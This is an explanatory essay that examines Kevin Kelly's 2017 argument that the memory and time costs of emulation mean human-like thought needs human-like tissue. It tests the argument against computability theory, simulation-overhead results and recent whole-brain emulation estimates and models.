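# Kevin Kelly's argument that the cost of emulation limits machine minds

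## What Kelly argued in 2017

In April 2017 the American writer Kevin Kelly published an essay against the expectation that computers will soon become superhuman, meaning better than people across the tasks that matter. Part of his case concerns the memory and time that emulation takes. He grants that any computer can in principle imitate any other, but this holds only for machines with unlimited memory and time, which real machines lack. He concludes that human thought will run well only on something close to human tissue, and that minds in silicon will be unlike ours. The argument borrows from the theory of computation, which Alan Turing and Alonzo Church helped to found in the 1930s. It bears on proposals to copy a human mind onto a computer, and more broadly on whether machines will outperform people.

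Kelly is a technology writer, not a computer scientist. He was the founding editor of *Wired* and a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. Backchannel, a technology publication at *Wired*, ran his essay on 25 April 2017 as *The AI Cargo Cult*. Two days later he put the text on his own site, The Technium, as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. The first title compares believers in superhuman AI to Pacific islanders who, as Kelly tells it, saw planes drop goods during the Second World War and prayed for decades for more. The Long Now Foundation described the essay as "widely-shared".

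Kelly was answering people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who took an AI takeover seriously, and a conference panel of nine experts who had all agreed that superhuman intelligence was inevitable and near. He identifies five assumptions behind the scenario and disputes each. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing, and that the human mind is specialised rather than general-purpose, and AIs will be specialised too. Against the third assumption, that "we can make human intelligence in silicon", he argues that any emulation of human thought on a different material "will be constrained by cost". He also argues that no dimension of intelligence goes on without limit and that progress depends on much besides intelligence.

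Kelly's first two claims are background for the third. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and that a squirrel that remembers where it hid several thousand acorns beats any human at that task. He therefore pictures a large space of possible minds, with human minds in one corner, and sees engineering as making trade-offs within that space. He compares AI to aircraft. Birds inspired them, but they fly with fixed wings and propellers, which no animal has. The third claim adds a reason from the theory of computation to expect machine minds to be very different from ours.

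### Machines that imitate machines

A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. A very small one adds one to a number written as a row of strokes. It starts on the leftmost stroke. If the current square has a stroke, it moves one square to the right; if the square is blank, it writes a stroke and stops. Given three strokes, it moves right three times, writes a fourth stroke in the blank square, and halts after four steps.

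A universal machine can run the program of any other Turing machine, given enough tape and steps. To run the little adder, it needs the adder's two rules in coded form on its own tape, next to the three strokes. For each of the adder's steps, it reads the current square, goes to the rules to find the one that applies, then returns, carries it out and marks its place. At the end the tape holds the same four strokes, but the universal machine has taken many more than four steps and used extra squares to store the rules. This is an example of emulation, which means running one system's process on another to reproduce the relevant behaviour step for step. The overhead is the factor by which the number of steps or the memory grows.

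Turing stated the result as "U will compute the same sequence as M", where U is the universal machine and M is the one it imitates. An essay from the Long Now Foundation quotes this line and concludes that a function "can be decoupled from its underlying implementation". The implementation still needs some physical material, called the substrate in this debate, such as silicon chips or, if brains compute, living neurons. In Every's transcript of an April 2025 interview, Kelly recalls that the computer scientist Danny Hillis even built a computer out of Tinkertoys, a construction toy. A Tinkertoy adder and a silicon adder give the same sum at different speeds, and Kelly's argument starts from that difference in speed.

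### From infinite tape to wet tissue

The third claim takes up only a few paragraphs of the essay. Laid out as premises, it runs like this:

1. People who expect superhuman AI rely on universal computation. If thinking is a computation, any universal machine can run it, so silicon can hold a human mind or a much smarter version of one.
2. The equivalence of all computers holds only given infinite memory ("tape") and infinite time.
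3. No real computer has either.
4. So two systems on "vastly different platforms won't be equivalent in real time", where running in real time means keeping pace with the original process.
5. So equivalent modes of thinking need equivalent substrates.
6. So very human-like thought needs "very human-like wet tissue", and big AIs on "dry silicon" will have minds unlike ours.

The argument's problems are in its inferences. Premise 3 is indisputable, and whether premise 2 holds depends on what the Church-Turing thesis (roughly, that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any step-by-step method can) guarantees.

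If equivalence is guaranteed only for machines with unlimited resources, then real machines have no such guarantee. In moving to premise 4, Kelly goes further and says that real machines on different platforms will *fail* to match. This stronger claim requires the overhead of emulating a brain to be larger than whatever speed advantage the emulating machine has, and Kelly gives no numbers to show that it is.

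Kelly presents premise 5 as a restatement of premise 4, and this is partly right. If vastly different platforms never match in real time, then any two systems that do match must run on platforms that are not vastly different. But premise 5 replaces "not vastly different" with "equivalent", which is far more demanding, and replaces keeping the same pace with having the same mode of thinking. An emulation of a person that ran a thousand times too slowly would be useless in conversation, yet it would still go through that person's thoughts. Kelly concedes this when he writes that "you can emulate human-type thinking in any matrix you want" so long as you ignore time and storage. His premises therefore imply that the substrate determines how fast a given process runs, but not that it determines what kind of process it is.

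A charitable way to fill the gap is to appeal to speed. A mind that acts in the world has to make decisions in time, so whoever builds one in silicon will use the operations that silicon performs efficiently, and the result will work less like neurons. Kelly comes close to saying this in his most careful sentence, where he writes that the physical matter "greatly influences the type of cognition that can be done well in real time". That is plausible, but it is a claim about what engineers will find worth building. It leaves open that somebody with enough computing power could build a human kind of mind anyway.

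Kelly presents the last step as an extension ("I will extend that further to claim") and supports it with a prediction that artificial brains grown from human-like neurons would think more like humans. He thinks such brains would be enormously expensive compared with making a human in the ordinary way. He also makes an argument that is independent of his claims about universal computation. People think with their whole bodies, he writes, including the nervous system of the gut, so an intelligence with a very different body would think differently.

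The best support for premise 4 comes two sections later, in Kelly's attack on "thinkism", his name for the belief that more intelligence is all that progress needs. He argues there that a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out, so a model of every molecule in every cell of a body would run slower than the body does. This is a reason to expect an emulation to be slower than what it emulates, but it applies only to *complete* simulations, and an emulation has to reproduce only the relevant behaviour. If most of what the molecules in a neuron do makes no difference to thought, a program can skip it and run faster. Kelly would probably answer with his remark that "everything real makes a difference to some extent", but that doesn't establish whether the extent is large enough to change what somebody thinks.

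### Two claims under one heading

Kelly's essay makes a weak claim and a strong one, and he moves between them without distinguishing them. The weak claim, expressed in the phrase "constrained by cost", is that emulating human thought on a machine unlike the brain takes time, memory or money, perhaps a great deal. The strong claim, expressed in the sentence about wet tissue, is that only similar substrates produce similar thinking.

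Different evidence would count against each claim. The weak claim is about the resources emulation requires, so better hardware can weaken its force. An emulation that is hopeless on one generation of hardware may be feasible, though still demanding, on the next. If the strong claim is true, no improvement in chips will help, but a single silicon system that thought in a recognisably human way and at human speed would show it to be false. The steps up to premise 3 give decent support to the weak claim, since emulation usually does carry an overhead, but very little to the strong one.

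Even the strong claim implies nothing about how capable the unlike minds would be. Kelly calls thinking differently from humans AI's "chief asset", because some problems in science and business may need a kind of thought that people lack. He had opened an earlier piece, *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015), with the same idea, that the most important thing about thinking machines is that they will "think different". He expects machines to exceed us in many dimensions but denies that any single machine will do everything better than we do. That denial rests much more on his first two claims, about dimensions and trade-offs, than on the third.

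Near the end of the essay, Kelly writes that he "could be wrong about these claims" and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity (a runaway growth of machine intelligence) is "greater than zero". He agrees with OpenAI and others who want to engineer friendly AI with values that match ours. He compares the risk to that of an asteroid strike, which he considers worth some preparation but too unlikely to govern policy on everything else.

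### Readers who agreed

The essay's admirers mostly praised parts other than the emulation argument. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who says he is "not a great fan" of Kelly's futurism, called it "a great essay" in The New Atlantis. He reproduced all five claims but discussed only the first two. He argued that asking which animal is the most intelligent is not really meaningful, since dogs read human tone and gesture better than chimpanzees do, while crows use tools that dogs cannot. Phylobotanist's *A good read on superhuman artificial intelligence* (2017) did not stress emulation either, and focused on the lack of exponential progress, the limits on intelligence and the trade-offs between abilities. The philosopher Bernard Stiegler, in a text centered on the artificiality of human thought (Stiegler 2023), likewise took from Kelly the picture of living things as many forms of intelligence.

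Ted Underwood, who studies literature with computational methods, wrote in April 2022 that the essay "mostly persuades me". New Savanna (2022), the blog that preserves the exchange, quotes several passages with approval, none of them about substrates. Underwood's one reservation was that Kelly may slightly understate how well things like parallel processing scale. This also bears on the third claim, though Underwood did not direct it there. A brain does many things at once, and if a machine can do more at once by adding processors, then memory and hardware can recover some of the time that is lost according to premise 4.

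The essay had critics from the start. A post on Princeton's CITP Blog, *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, cited it as a good example of an unconvincing argument that machines will not surpass us.

### What Kelly has said since

Kelly has made the substrate argument at least twice. In Voices in AI's *Episode 75*, a podcast from about 2018, he told the host, Byron Reese, that once resources are finite the substrate "will determine the kind of mind that you can have", a stronger claim than the "greatly influences" of 2017. He added that the only way to get anything like us is to replicate our bodies and tissues exactly.

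Kelly later gave a milder version of the argument on Hunger for Wholeness' *How to Face the Future with Kevin Kelly (Part 2)*, a podcast recorded after his 2023 book *Excellent Advice for Living*. When the theologian Ilia Delio asked him about downloading a brain, he repeated the same steps, including infinite time and space, but called the conclusion his "conjecture" and limited it to "truly, absolutely human-like thinking". He said a mind on another substrate "might be very much like a human" without being exactly like one. In his view, the substrate hardly matters for simple things, but differences in timing start to matter when the thinking gets very complicated. He allowed that you could download a human mind into something else, though it probably would not feel the same to the person.

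Kelly concedes a good deal here. In 2017 he argued that silicon would produce "unhuman-like minds", but now he allows that it may produce one very much like ours, with some difference remaining. Much of that difference now concerns how existence feels from the inside, which an argument about memory and running time does not address. And in the 2025 interview where he brought up the Tinkertoy computer, Kelly suggested that a basic element of cognition, such as the process of deduction, "could be agnostic to the actual platform". He was speaking of the elements and not of the complex minds they make up, so he can hold both views. But if the elements can move from one platform to another, he needs to explain why their combination cannot.

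In his recent essays, Kelly keeps the conclusion but mostly drops the argument. In The Technium's *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), a memo he wrote in November 2024, he says that "not one" species of AI will think like a human and again counts this as their chief benefit, but he doesn't appeal to Church or Turing. In The Technium's *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), he proposes that reasoning from knowledge, a sense of the physical world, and continuous learning could together make "something like a human intelligence." He writes that language models already "greatly" exceed people in reasoning from knowledge but lack the other two. He names software, computing load and perhaps the need for a new model architecture as obstacles, but not the lack of biological tissue. In a June 2026 post on The Technium, he similarly asks what training source could supply intuition and greater creativity.

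In autumn 2026, Kelly returned to cost in The Technium's *Most Improbable Agent of You*. He describes the brain as a tiny supercomputer that runs on 25 watts, while today's leading AI needs gigawatts and data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars. He uses this contrast, which could have supported his 2017 argument, to predict that AI will shrink. He estimates that the cost of a given AI capability halves every six or seven months, so that within about a decade, if Moore's law continues, an individual could afford to train a model as capable as the current best. This estimate concerns the cost of what a machine can do, not the cost of emulating a person. Kelly still expects machine minds to be strange. In *Swarm Intelligence* (October 2026), he imagines a planetary network of AIs whose thinking "will certainly be unhuman" because of the network's scale.

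## What Turing equivalence says about memory and time

Kelly has mostly stopped appealing to Church and Turing, but his 2017 argument depended on their thesis, which he described inaccurately. In The Technium, he wrongly dated the "Church-Turing hypothesis" to 1950 and gave its starting point as "Given infinite tape [memory] and time, all computation is equivalent." That sentence conflates a philosophical claim with a mathematical theorem, and neither requires infinite time to produce a result.

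### What Church and Turing claimed

Church and Turing separately published proofs in 1936 that no method can decide, for every formula of a standard logical system, whether the formula has a proof. To prove this, they needed an exact account of what a method is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023) lists four conditions for what logicians call an effective method. It consists of finitely many exact instructions. It gives the result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error. A person could follow it, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil, and following it takes no insight or ingenuity.

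The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function that a person could compute by an effective method. A function here is a rule that assigns an output to each input. Church stated his version in terms of the lambda calculus, a notation for computing by repeated substitution, and Turing proved that the two versions cover the same functions. The logician Stephen Kleene introduced the name "Church's thesis" in 1952 and "Church-Turing thesis" in 1967, so neither the claim nor its name dates from 1950.

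Turing thought that every argument for the thesis ultimately appealed to intuition, because the thesis connects an informal idea to a precise one. He did prove that his universal machine can compute whatever any Turing machine can. Kelly's "all computation is equivalent" is closer to this theorem than to the thesis, but the theorem covers only Turing machines, while premise 2 (that computers are equivalent only given infinite memory and time) is about every computer, including brains if brains compute.

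Turing also knew about the limitation that Kelly accuses others of overlooking. In his 1945 design for the ACE, an early electronic computer, he wrote that the machine could solve those problems that a human clerk could solve by following fixed rules within set limits on paper and time.

### Unbounded tape and finite memory

A Turing machine's tape is unbounded, meaning its length has no limit set in advance. Mathematicians define it this way so that one definition covers inputs of every length. A machine that halts after t steps has visited at most t + 1 squares, because it moves at most one square per step. The small adder from the previous section, given three strokes, used four squares, and more tape would not have changed what it did. Any computation that finishes would also finish on a real machine with enough memory.

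If a system has a finite number of states, and N bits describe everything about it that affects what it does next, an emulator needs about N bits of memory, plus room for the program and some working space (perhaps a second copy of the state, if all the parts change at once). The emulator stores the N bits, works out the next state, overwrites the old one and repeats, so running it for a century takes no more memory than running it for a second. A system with a billion bits of state needs roughly 125 megabytes, which fits on any phone.

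Even without a fixed N, memory need not grow in step with running time. In 1975 Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant showed how to simulate t steps of a machine with several tapes using about t/log t tape squares. Williams's *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) reduced this to about √(t log t). For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the memory needed from 25 billion squares to about 6 million. The saving requires a great many extra steps, so it doesn't help anyone who wants a fast emulation, but it does mean that an engineer can trade memory against time. Kelly's premise combines them into a single obstacle, although time is the one that could seriously limit emulation.

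### Why the thesis does not cover brains

Kelly also concedes more than the thesis supports when he writes, "Yes, all thinking is equivalent if you ignore time," because this presupposes that thinking is computation. The philosopher Jack Copeland calls a mistake of this kind the Church-Turing fallacy. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, describes it as supposing that if the mind is a mechanism, then the thesis, or some result of Church's or Turing's, implies that Turing machines can simulate it. The thesis is about what a person can calculate by rote, so applying it to neurons requires first showing that what they do is calculable in that sense.

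Piccinini finds perhaps the earliest example in a 1951 paper by John von Neumann, and a later one in Paul and Patricia Churchland, who wrote in 1990 that a digital computer with the right program and enough memory and time can compute any "rule-governed" function. This is false, because the function that gives 1 if a given Turing machine eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever has a clear rule, but no Turing machine can compute it.

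A separate claim, now called the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis, would cover brains because they are finite physical systems. It holds that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram independently proposed versions of it in 1985. But the thesis is a claim about the laws of nature, and nothing Church or Turing argued in 1936 supports it. Piccinini contrasts "bold" theses like this one, which apply to all physical systems, with a "modest" thesis that applies only to systems that compute. The modest thesis is more plausible, but applying it to brains requires showing by other means that they compute.

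The bold thesis has trouble with randomness, since no Turing machine can generate a truly random sequence, and with continuous quantities, which a digital machine can only approximate. Neither problem seems to rule out emulation, because an approximation may be good enough, and a computer can take random numbers from a noisy physical source if noise in the brain turns out to matter. In *The Church-Turing Thesis* (2019), Copeland and Shagrir reported "not a shred of evidence" that an even stronger physical thesis is false in the actual universe, though they thought it premature to assert that it is true. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry likewise leaves open whether a finished neuroscience will need functions that no effective method can calculate.

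If thinking required uncomputable processes, no amount of memory or time would be enough to simulate it exactly, and Kelly would have a much stronger argument against digital minds. But he accepts that thinking is computable and bases his argument on how much memory and time emulation would take.

### Computable in principle, useless in practice

There is a good case that time limits what machines can compute in practice. The Stanford entry's example of an effective method is the truth-table test, which checks whether a logical formula is true under every assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments. With 100 variables, a computer that checked a billion assignments a second would need about 40 trillion years. The test meets all four conditions for an effective method, but it is useless for a formula of that size.

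A well-known thought experiment applies the same point to conversation, using a table that lists every possible conversation up to some length, with the reply a particular person would give to each. Anyone conversing by keyboard would be unable to tell a machine that looked up its replies in this table from that person. Because the table is finite, a Turing machine can use it, so computability theory alone cannot show that machines will never hold a human conversation. But even for exchanges of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, the table would need more than 10³⁰⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

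This is the best reading of premise 2. Kelly is right that people who expect silicon minds need more than universality to support their view, because a proof that *some* machine can reproduce a person's conversation doesn't rule out every such machine being larger than the universe.

To establish a limit on silicon from this, Kelly would have to show that every method is about as wasteful as the lookup table. Nobody has shown this, and there is little prospect of a proof. Computer scientists have not even settled the far better defined question of whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The claim is also doubtful because a brain fits inside a skull, answers within a second or so, and holds conversations without an astronomically large table. If the brain does this by ordinary computation, a program that follows the same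 steps will need no more memory and time than the brain does, apart from the overhead of emulation.

### How much slower one machine runs another

The extended Church-Turing thesis is a conjecture about how large that overhead can get. As Andrew Yao stated it in 2003, if any device can compute a function in time T, a Turing machine can compute it in time Tᵏ, where k is a fixed number that depends on the problem. This growth is polynomial, whereas the truth-table test grows exponentially. When T is 100, T² is 10,000 and 2ᵀ is about 10³⁰. If the extended thesis is true, and if what a brain does counts as computing a function, then emulating a brain does not require anything like the giant table.

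The invariance thesis of Slot and van Emde Boas (1984) also sets a bound on memory. Forster, Kunze and Roth (2019), in *The Weak Call-By-Value λ-Calculus is Reasonable for Both Time and Space*, describe it as the claim that any reasonable machine can emulate any other with at most a polynomial increase in time and a constant-factor increase in memory.

Forster and colleagues proved that this holds between Turing machines and a version of Church's lambda calculus, for computations that end in "true" or "false". Neither of the two obvious ways to emulate the calculus works by itself. If the Turing machine carries out every substitution literally, it stays within the memory bound but may take exponentially longer, because a short calculation can produce enormous intermediate expressions. If it stores pointers to shared pieces instead, the time stays polynomial, but the pointers can take up too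 much memory. Their machine therefore tries substitution first and switches to pointers only once the expressions are large enough that the pointers fit within the memory bound. Two emulations of the same process on the same machine can thus differ exponentially in speed, so an emulation may be slow only because it uses a poor method.

The extended thesis is an empirical claim, and quantum computing may be an exception to it. Peter Shor's algorithm would let a quantum computer find the prime factors of a number in polynomial time, much faster than the best known method for ordinary computers. Copeland and Shagrir call this a potential but controversial counterexample, since some computer scientists doubt that the quantum computer it requires is a physically reasonable machine. An exception would help Kelly only if human thought relied on this sort of quantum computation. Even then, the obvious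 machine to run such a mind would be a quantum computer, which need not be made of tissue.

Even a polynomial overhead can make emulation too slow to be practical. *Single-tape and Multi-tape Turing machines through the lens of the Grossone methodology* (2013) describes how a single-tape Turing machine can imitate one with several tapes. The single-tape machine divides its tape into parallel tracks, two for each original tape, and marks the position of each original head. To imitate one step, it has to sweep across the whole stretch between the outermost marks, which can grow with every step. Imitating t steps therefore takes up to about t² steps.

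A second tape makes emulation much faster. *On the Tape-Number Problem for Deterministic Time Classes* (Hemmerling, 2013) gives the best known general bound for two tapes as about t log t, a result from the early days of complexity theory. The emulating machine keeps the symbols that each head is using nearby and rarely moves long blocks. Shifting a block of 1,000 squares takes about 1,000 steps, but is needed only about once every 1,000 emulated steps. Each block size therefore adds a roughly constant number of steps per emulated step, and there are about log t sizes.

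For an original computation of a million steps, ignoring constant factors, the worst cases are:

| Machine | Steps | Time at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Original, many tapes | 10⁶ | 0.001 seconds |
| Emulation on two tapes | 2 × 10⁷ | 0.02 seconds |
| Emulation on one tape | 10¹² | about 17 minutes |

The second tape saves a factor of 50,000, and the machine's material hasn't changed at all.

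### Machines that cannot keep up

Some theorems support premise 4, that systems on vastly different platforms won't match in real time. In this literature, a machine works in real time if it takes at most a fixed number of steps between one input symbol and the next. Hemmerling reports that Aanderaa proved in 1974 that machines with k tapes can do things in real time that machines with k − 1 tapes cannot, however large k is.

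*Two heads are better than two tapes*, by Jiang, Seiferas and Vitányi, studies a machine that reads a string of 0s and 1s, then a marker, then more digits. After each new digit, it must report whether the digits since the marker match the beginning of the string. A tape with two heads can do this without pausing, since one head can record the string while the other waits at the start to compare. Three tapes with one head each can also do it, but the paper proves that two cannot. A machine with a single one-head tape will get the right answers eventually, but it has to stop and rewind when the marker arrives, and the pause grows with the length of the string. Kelly's remark that real time is "often a life-or-death difference" fits this machine well.

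So premise 4 is provably true for some pairs of machines, if their steps take equally long, but it isn't true for all pairs. Jiang and colleagues also cite a proof that four single-head tapes can imitate a two-head tape without losing any time.

These results all concern how many tapes and heads a machine has. They hold for a two-tape machine whether it is made of silicon, brass or neurons. Kelly starts with "platforms", which could mean designs, and ends with "substrates", which means materials. The results support a claim about designs but give no reason to extend it to materials.

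### Speed against overhead

Material does matter in one respect, which is how long each step takes. The speed of an emulation, compared with the original, is:

**(host's steps per second ÷ original's steps per second) ÷ overhead**

If the host takes steps a million times faster than the original and needs 1,000 of them to imitate one original step, the emulation runs 1,000 times faster than the original. With an overhead of a billion steps it would run 1,000 times slower, and with an overhead of a million it would run at the same speed. Premise 5, that equivalent thinking requires an equivalent substrate, holds only if the overhead exceeds the speed advantage on every unlike material that anyone could ever use. The existence of some overhead is far from enough to establish this.

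Kelly could rightly object that overhead sometimes grows as a computation goes on, so a fixed speed advantage eventually runs out. If the single-tape machine in the matching task were a million times faster than the two-headed machine, it could rewind a million-symbol string in the time the two-headed machine takes for one step, but a billion-symbol string would put it 1,000 steps behind. How soon the advantage runs out depends on how fast the overhead grows. When a one-tape machine emulates a many-tape one, a millionfold advantage may last for only about a million steps. With two tapes, the overhead grows like log t, and the same advantage would last for a number of steps about 300,000 digits long. If the original has only N bits of state, the overhead eventually stops growing, because the host never has to search through much more than N bits. Ordinary computers also go straight to a location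 in memory instead of winding through a tape.

Parallelism is more of a problem. In John Conway's Game of Life, cells in a grid switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours, and all the cells update at once. Copeland and Shagrir point out that a Turing machine can simulate this but can't duplicate it, because it changes only one square at a time. It has to work through the grid cell by cell and keep the old values until it has finished, so that it doesn't update a cell using its neighbours' new states. A serial host therefore needs extra time and memory to emulate components that work simultaneously.

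In the example above, suppose the original has a million components that all update together, and the host needs 1,000 steps to emulate each component's update. The host now needs a billion steps for each update of the original, so the emulation runs 1,000 times slower than the original instead of 1,000 times faster. A host with 1,000 equally fast processors would match the original's speed, and one with a million would again be 1,000 times faster. Those processors can be silicon, because the serial host lacked parallelism, not living cells.

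This arithmetic assumes that the work divides evenly and that the processors never wait for one another. When each component depends on thousands of distant ones, moving the signals could take longer than computing them. That is probably the best place to look for an overhead large enough to make premise 4 true of brains, but its size has to be measured and can't be derived from Turing's theorem.

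## What it costs to emulate a brain

The speed and cost of a silicon brain would depend first on how much detail it has to copy. A program might track only the times when each neuron fires, or it might also track the voltage along every branch of the cell, or the position of every molecule. Kelly's weak claim, that emulation "will be constrained by cost", becomes harder to dispute as the required detail increases.

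### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated what a computer model of a particular human brain would need at successive levels of detail. At the spiking level, a model neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total crosses a threshold. One level down, the model divides each neuron into compartments and follows the voltages and ion channels in each. Lower levels add the cell's chemistry. The estimates for running in real time, in arithmetic operations per second, were:

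| What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Firing and connections of each neuron | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Voltages and ion channels in each compartment | 10,000 | 10²² |
| Also metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Also proteins and gene expression | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

Each processing figure comes from multiplying three rough guesses. For the compartment level, 10¹⁵ compartments each need 1,000 operations, 10,000 times a second, which makes 10²² operations a second. For the spiking level, 10¹⁵ connections each need ten operations, 1,000 times a second, which makes 10¹⁹. Sandberg and Bostrom printed 10¹⁸, but they claimed only to be guessing at orders of magnitude. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants expected emulation to need a level of detail between the spiking level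 and the level of metabolites. The processing estimates for those two levels differ by a factor of ten million.

China's LineShine supercomputer ran at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in a 2026 ranking, according to Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*. That exceeds the printed estimate for emulating a brain with spiking neurons, but it is about 4,500 times too slow for a model that divides neurons into compartments. Its memory, about 13,000 terabytes, would be enough for either. Sandberg and Bostrom projected that a million dollars would buy a machine capable of spiking-level emulation by 2019 in their more optimistic scenario and by 2042 in their more cautious one.

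*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) examines how much computing is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations per second was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. The lower figure is one ten-millionth of the compartment-level estimate, and LineShine can perform about 2,000 times as many operations per second.

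Matching a brain's performance can take so much less computation than emulating it because the machine can use any method. Someone who multiplies two seven-digit numbers in their head uses an enormous number of synaptic events. An emulation of that person has to reproduce those events, at whatever level of detail matters, while a calculator gets the same answer in a handful of operations. Carlsmith based some of his estimates on the brain's mechanisms, but modelled them only as closely as performance required. His figures also assume enough memory and the right software, which he warned "may be very hard to create".

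### What simulations have achieved

Whole-brain models are most advanced for the fruit fly, because researchers have mapped its wiring. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Philip Shiu, a co-author of the report, built with colleagues in 2024. It has 127,400 simple spiking neurons joined by more than 50 million synapses. The team fitted a single number, the overall strength of a synapse, so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would strongly activate a neuron that extends its feeding tube. When they compared the model's predictions with recordings from real flies and with experiments that silenced or activated particular neurons, the model was right in 91% of 164 cases.

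Computing power is barely a constraint at this size, since a network as large as an insect's nervous system runs on a single graphics processor. The fly model's main weakness is what it leaves out. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, it has no direct electrical connections between cells, and it mostly omits the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. The 164 tests mainly concerned feeding and grooming, which are a small part of what a fly does.

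The largest detailed simulation of a mammal's cortex, reported by Kuriyama and colleagues in November 2025, modeled the whole mouse cortex with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on 145,728 nodes (separate computers) of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. Such detail doesn't guarantee accuracy. An earlier model of a small part of the mouse's visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons, reproduced several features of recordings from live mice. Researchers later found that it didn't match another electrical measurement, and corrected this by adjusting the connections and adding feedback from other brain areas.

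Researchers have used simpler neurons in human-scale models. Zanichelli and colleagues report the speeds of two such models. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu et al., 2023), which describes one of them, gives the speed of an earlier network for comparison. All three use spiking neurons.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Seconds of computing per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier large network | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer | 2,482 |
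| Human-scale cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes of the K computer | 578 |
| Human-scale whole brain (Lu and colleagues) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 |

At its slowest, the whole-brain model would need almost 20 hours for a ten-minute conversation. Dividing the number of synapses by the slowdown gives a rough measure of how large a network each machine could run in real time. The result is 11.1 trillion ÷ 2,482, or about 4.5 billion synapses, for the earlier network and 47.8 trillion ÷ 119, or about 400 billion, for the whole-brain model. That is a 90-fold improvement, though the models and firing rates differ. Another improvement of similar size would bring the whole-brain model close to real time.

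Faster arithmetic alone won't make brain emulation efficient. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 LineShine nodes. They sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, about 1% of the nodes' theoretical peak. Delivering a spike takes little arithmetic, but the processor has to fetch synapses scattered across its memory, and the nodes have to exchange huge numbers of tiny messages. This supports the suspicion that moving signals is the main source of overhead. Zanichelli and colleagues report that over the past two decades, peak processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed of connections between chips has grown by a factor of only 1.4 over the same interval.

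The human-scale models also avoid using much of the computing resources that copying a real person would take. The synapses in Feng and colleagues' network have random strengths that never change, so the network can't learn. Because the strengths are random, the program can regenerate the synapses from a short code instead of storing them, which helped cut memory use to 22% of the usual amount in a test. Nobody could do this with a person's memories, because they depend on particular connections shaped by experience.

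Checks against human brains have been loose. Feng and colleagues showed plausible firing patterns for healthy and epileptic tissue, but they acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and brain scans. Lu and colleagues tuned their model to scans, and its activity then correlated at 0.75 with the measured signal across the cortex. The cerebellum model produced realistic firing rates during a reflex eye movement. None of these models behaves like a person. Their slowdowns show how hard it is to run a network the size of a human brain, and a working emulation might need far more detail.

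### Does a faster simulation leave out the mind?

These models run as fast as they do because they leave out most of the brain's chemistry. This fits Kelly's argument in The Technium that a simulation can run faster than the thing it simulates only by leaving something out.

One of the essay's first commenters objected that emulators reproduce 1980s home computers exactly, yet run their programs much faster than the originals did. Phylobotanist answers that a mind is the process of a brain operating, not software that someone could copy, so an exact copy would have to include every molecule.

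Kelly's answer assumes what it needs to show. The old computer's program was also a physical process, in which currents flowed through a chip. The emulator does leave something out, as Kelly says it must, because it ignores the currents and reproduces only the bits they represented. But only the bits affected what the program did. His argument works against emulating minds only if brains have no equivalent of bits, meaning no level of description below which the details stop mattering.

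Sandberg and Bostrom call the existence of such a level "scale separation". Physicists can predict how a laser's light grows and fades without following its individual atoms, but they have no comparable shortcut for fluid turbulence, because small eddies affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains resemble turbulence at every scale. They also mention a finding that favours Kelly, that stimulating single neurons influenced sensory decisions. This is a reason to include individual neurons, which every model described above does, but it is little evidence that an emulation must also include molecules.

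Noise is another reason to think that an emulation can skip some detail. The brain's activity varies even in identical circumstances, so an emulation couldn't reproduce one exact course of events and wouldn't need to. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that if an emulation's errors are smaller than this natural variation, its behaviour will be practically indistinguishable from something the original brain might have done.

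The fly model is the best evidence so far that thought, or at least behaviour, can survive large omissions. It has no molecules and almost no chemistry, yet it predicted most of the experimental results. Kelly could reply, and may be right, that feeding and grooming are simple, while human memory and mood depend on the slow chemical changes that the model ignores. Zanichelli and colleagues call the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs "central" and "unresolved". Whether the omission argument holds is therefore a question for experiments on brains, and Kelly's general point about simulations can't settle it.

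### Energy

The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. Jon Peddie Research's *China’s LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* reports that the supercomputer LineShine draws 42 megawatts. That is about two million times as much power as the brain uses.

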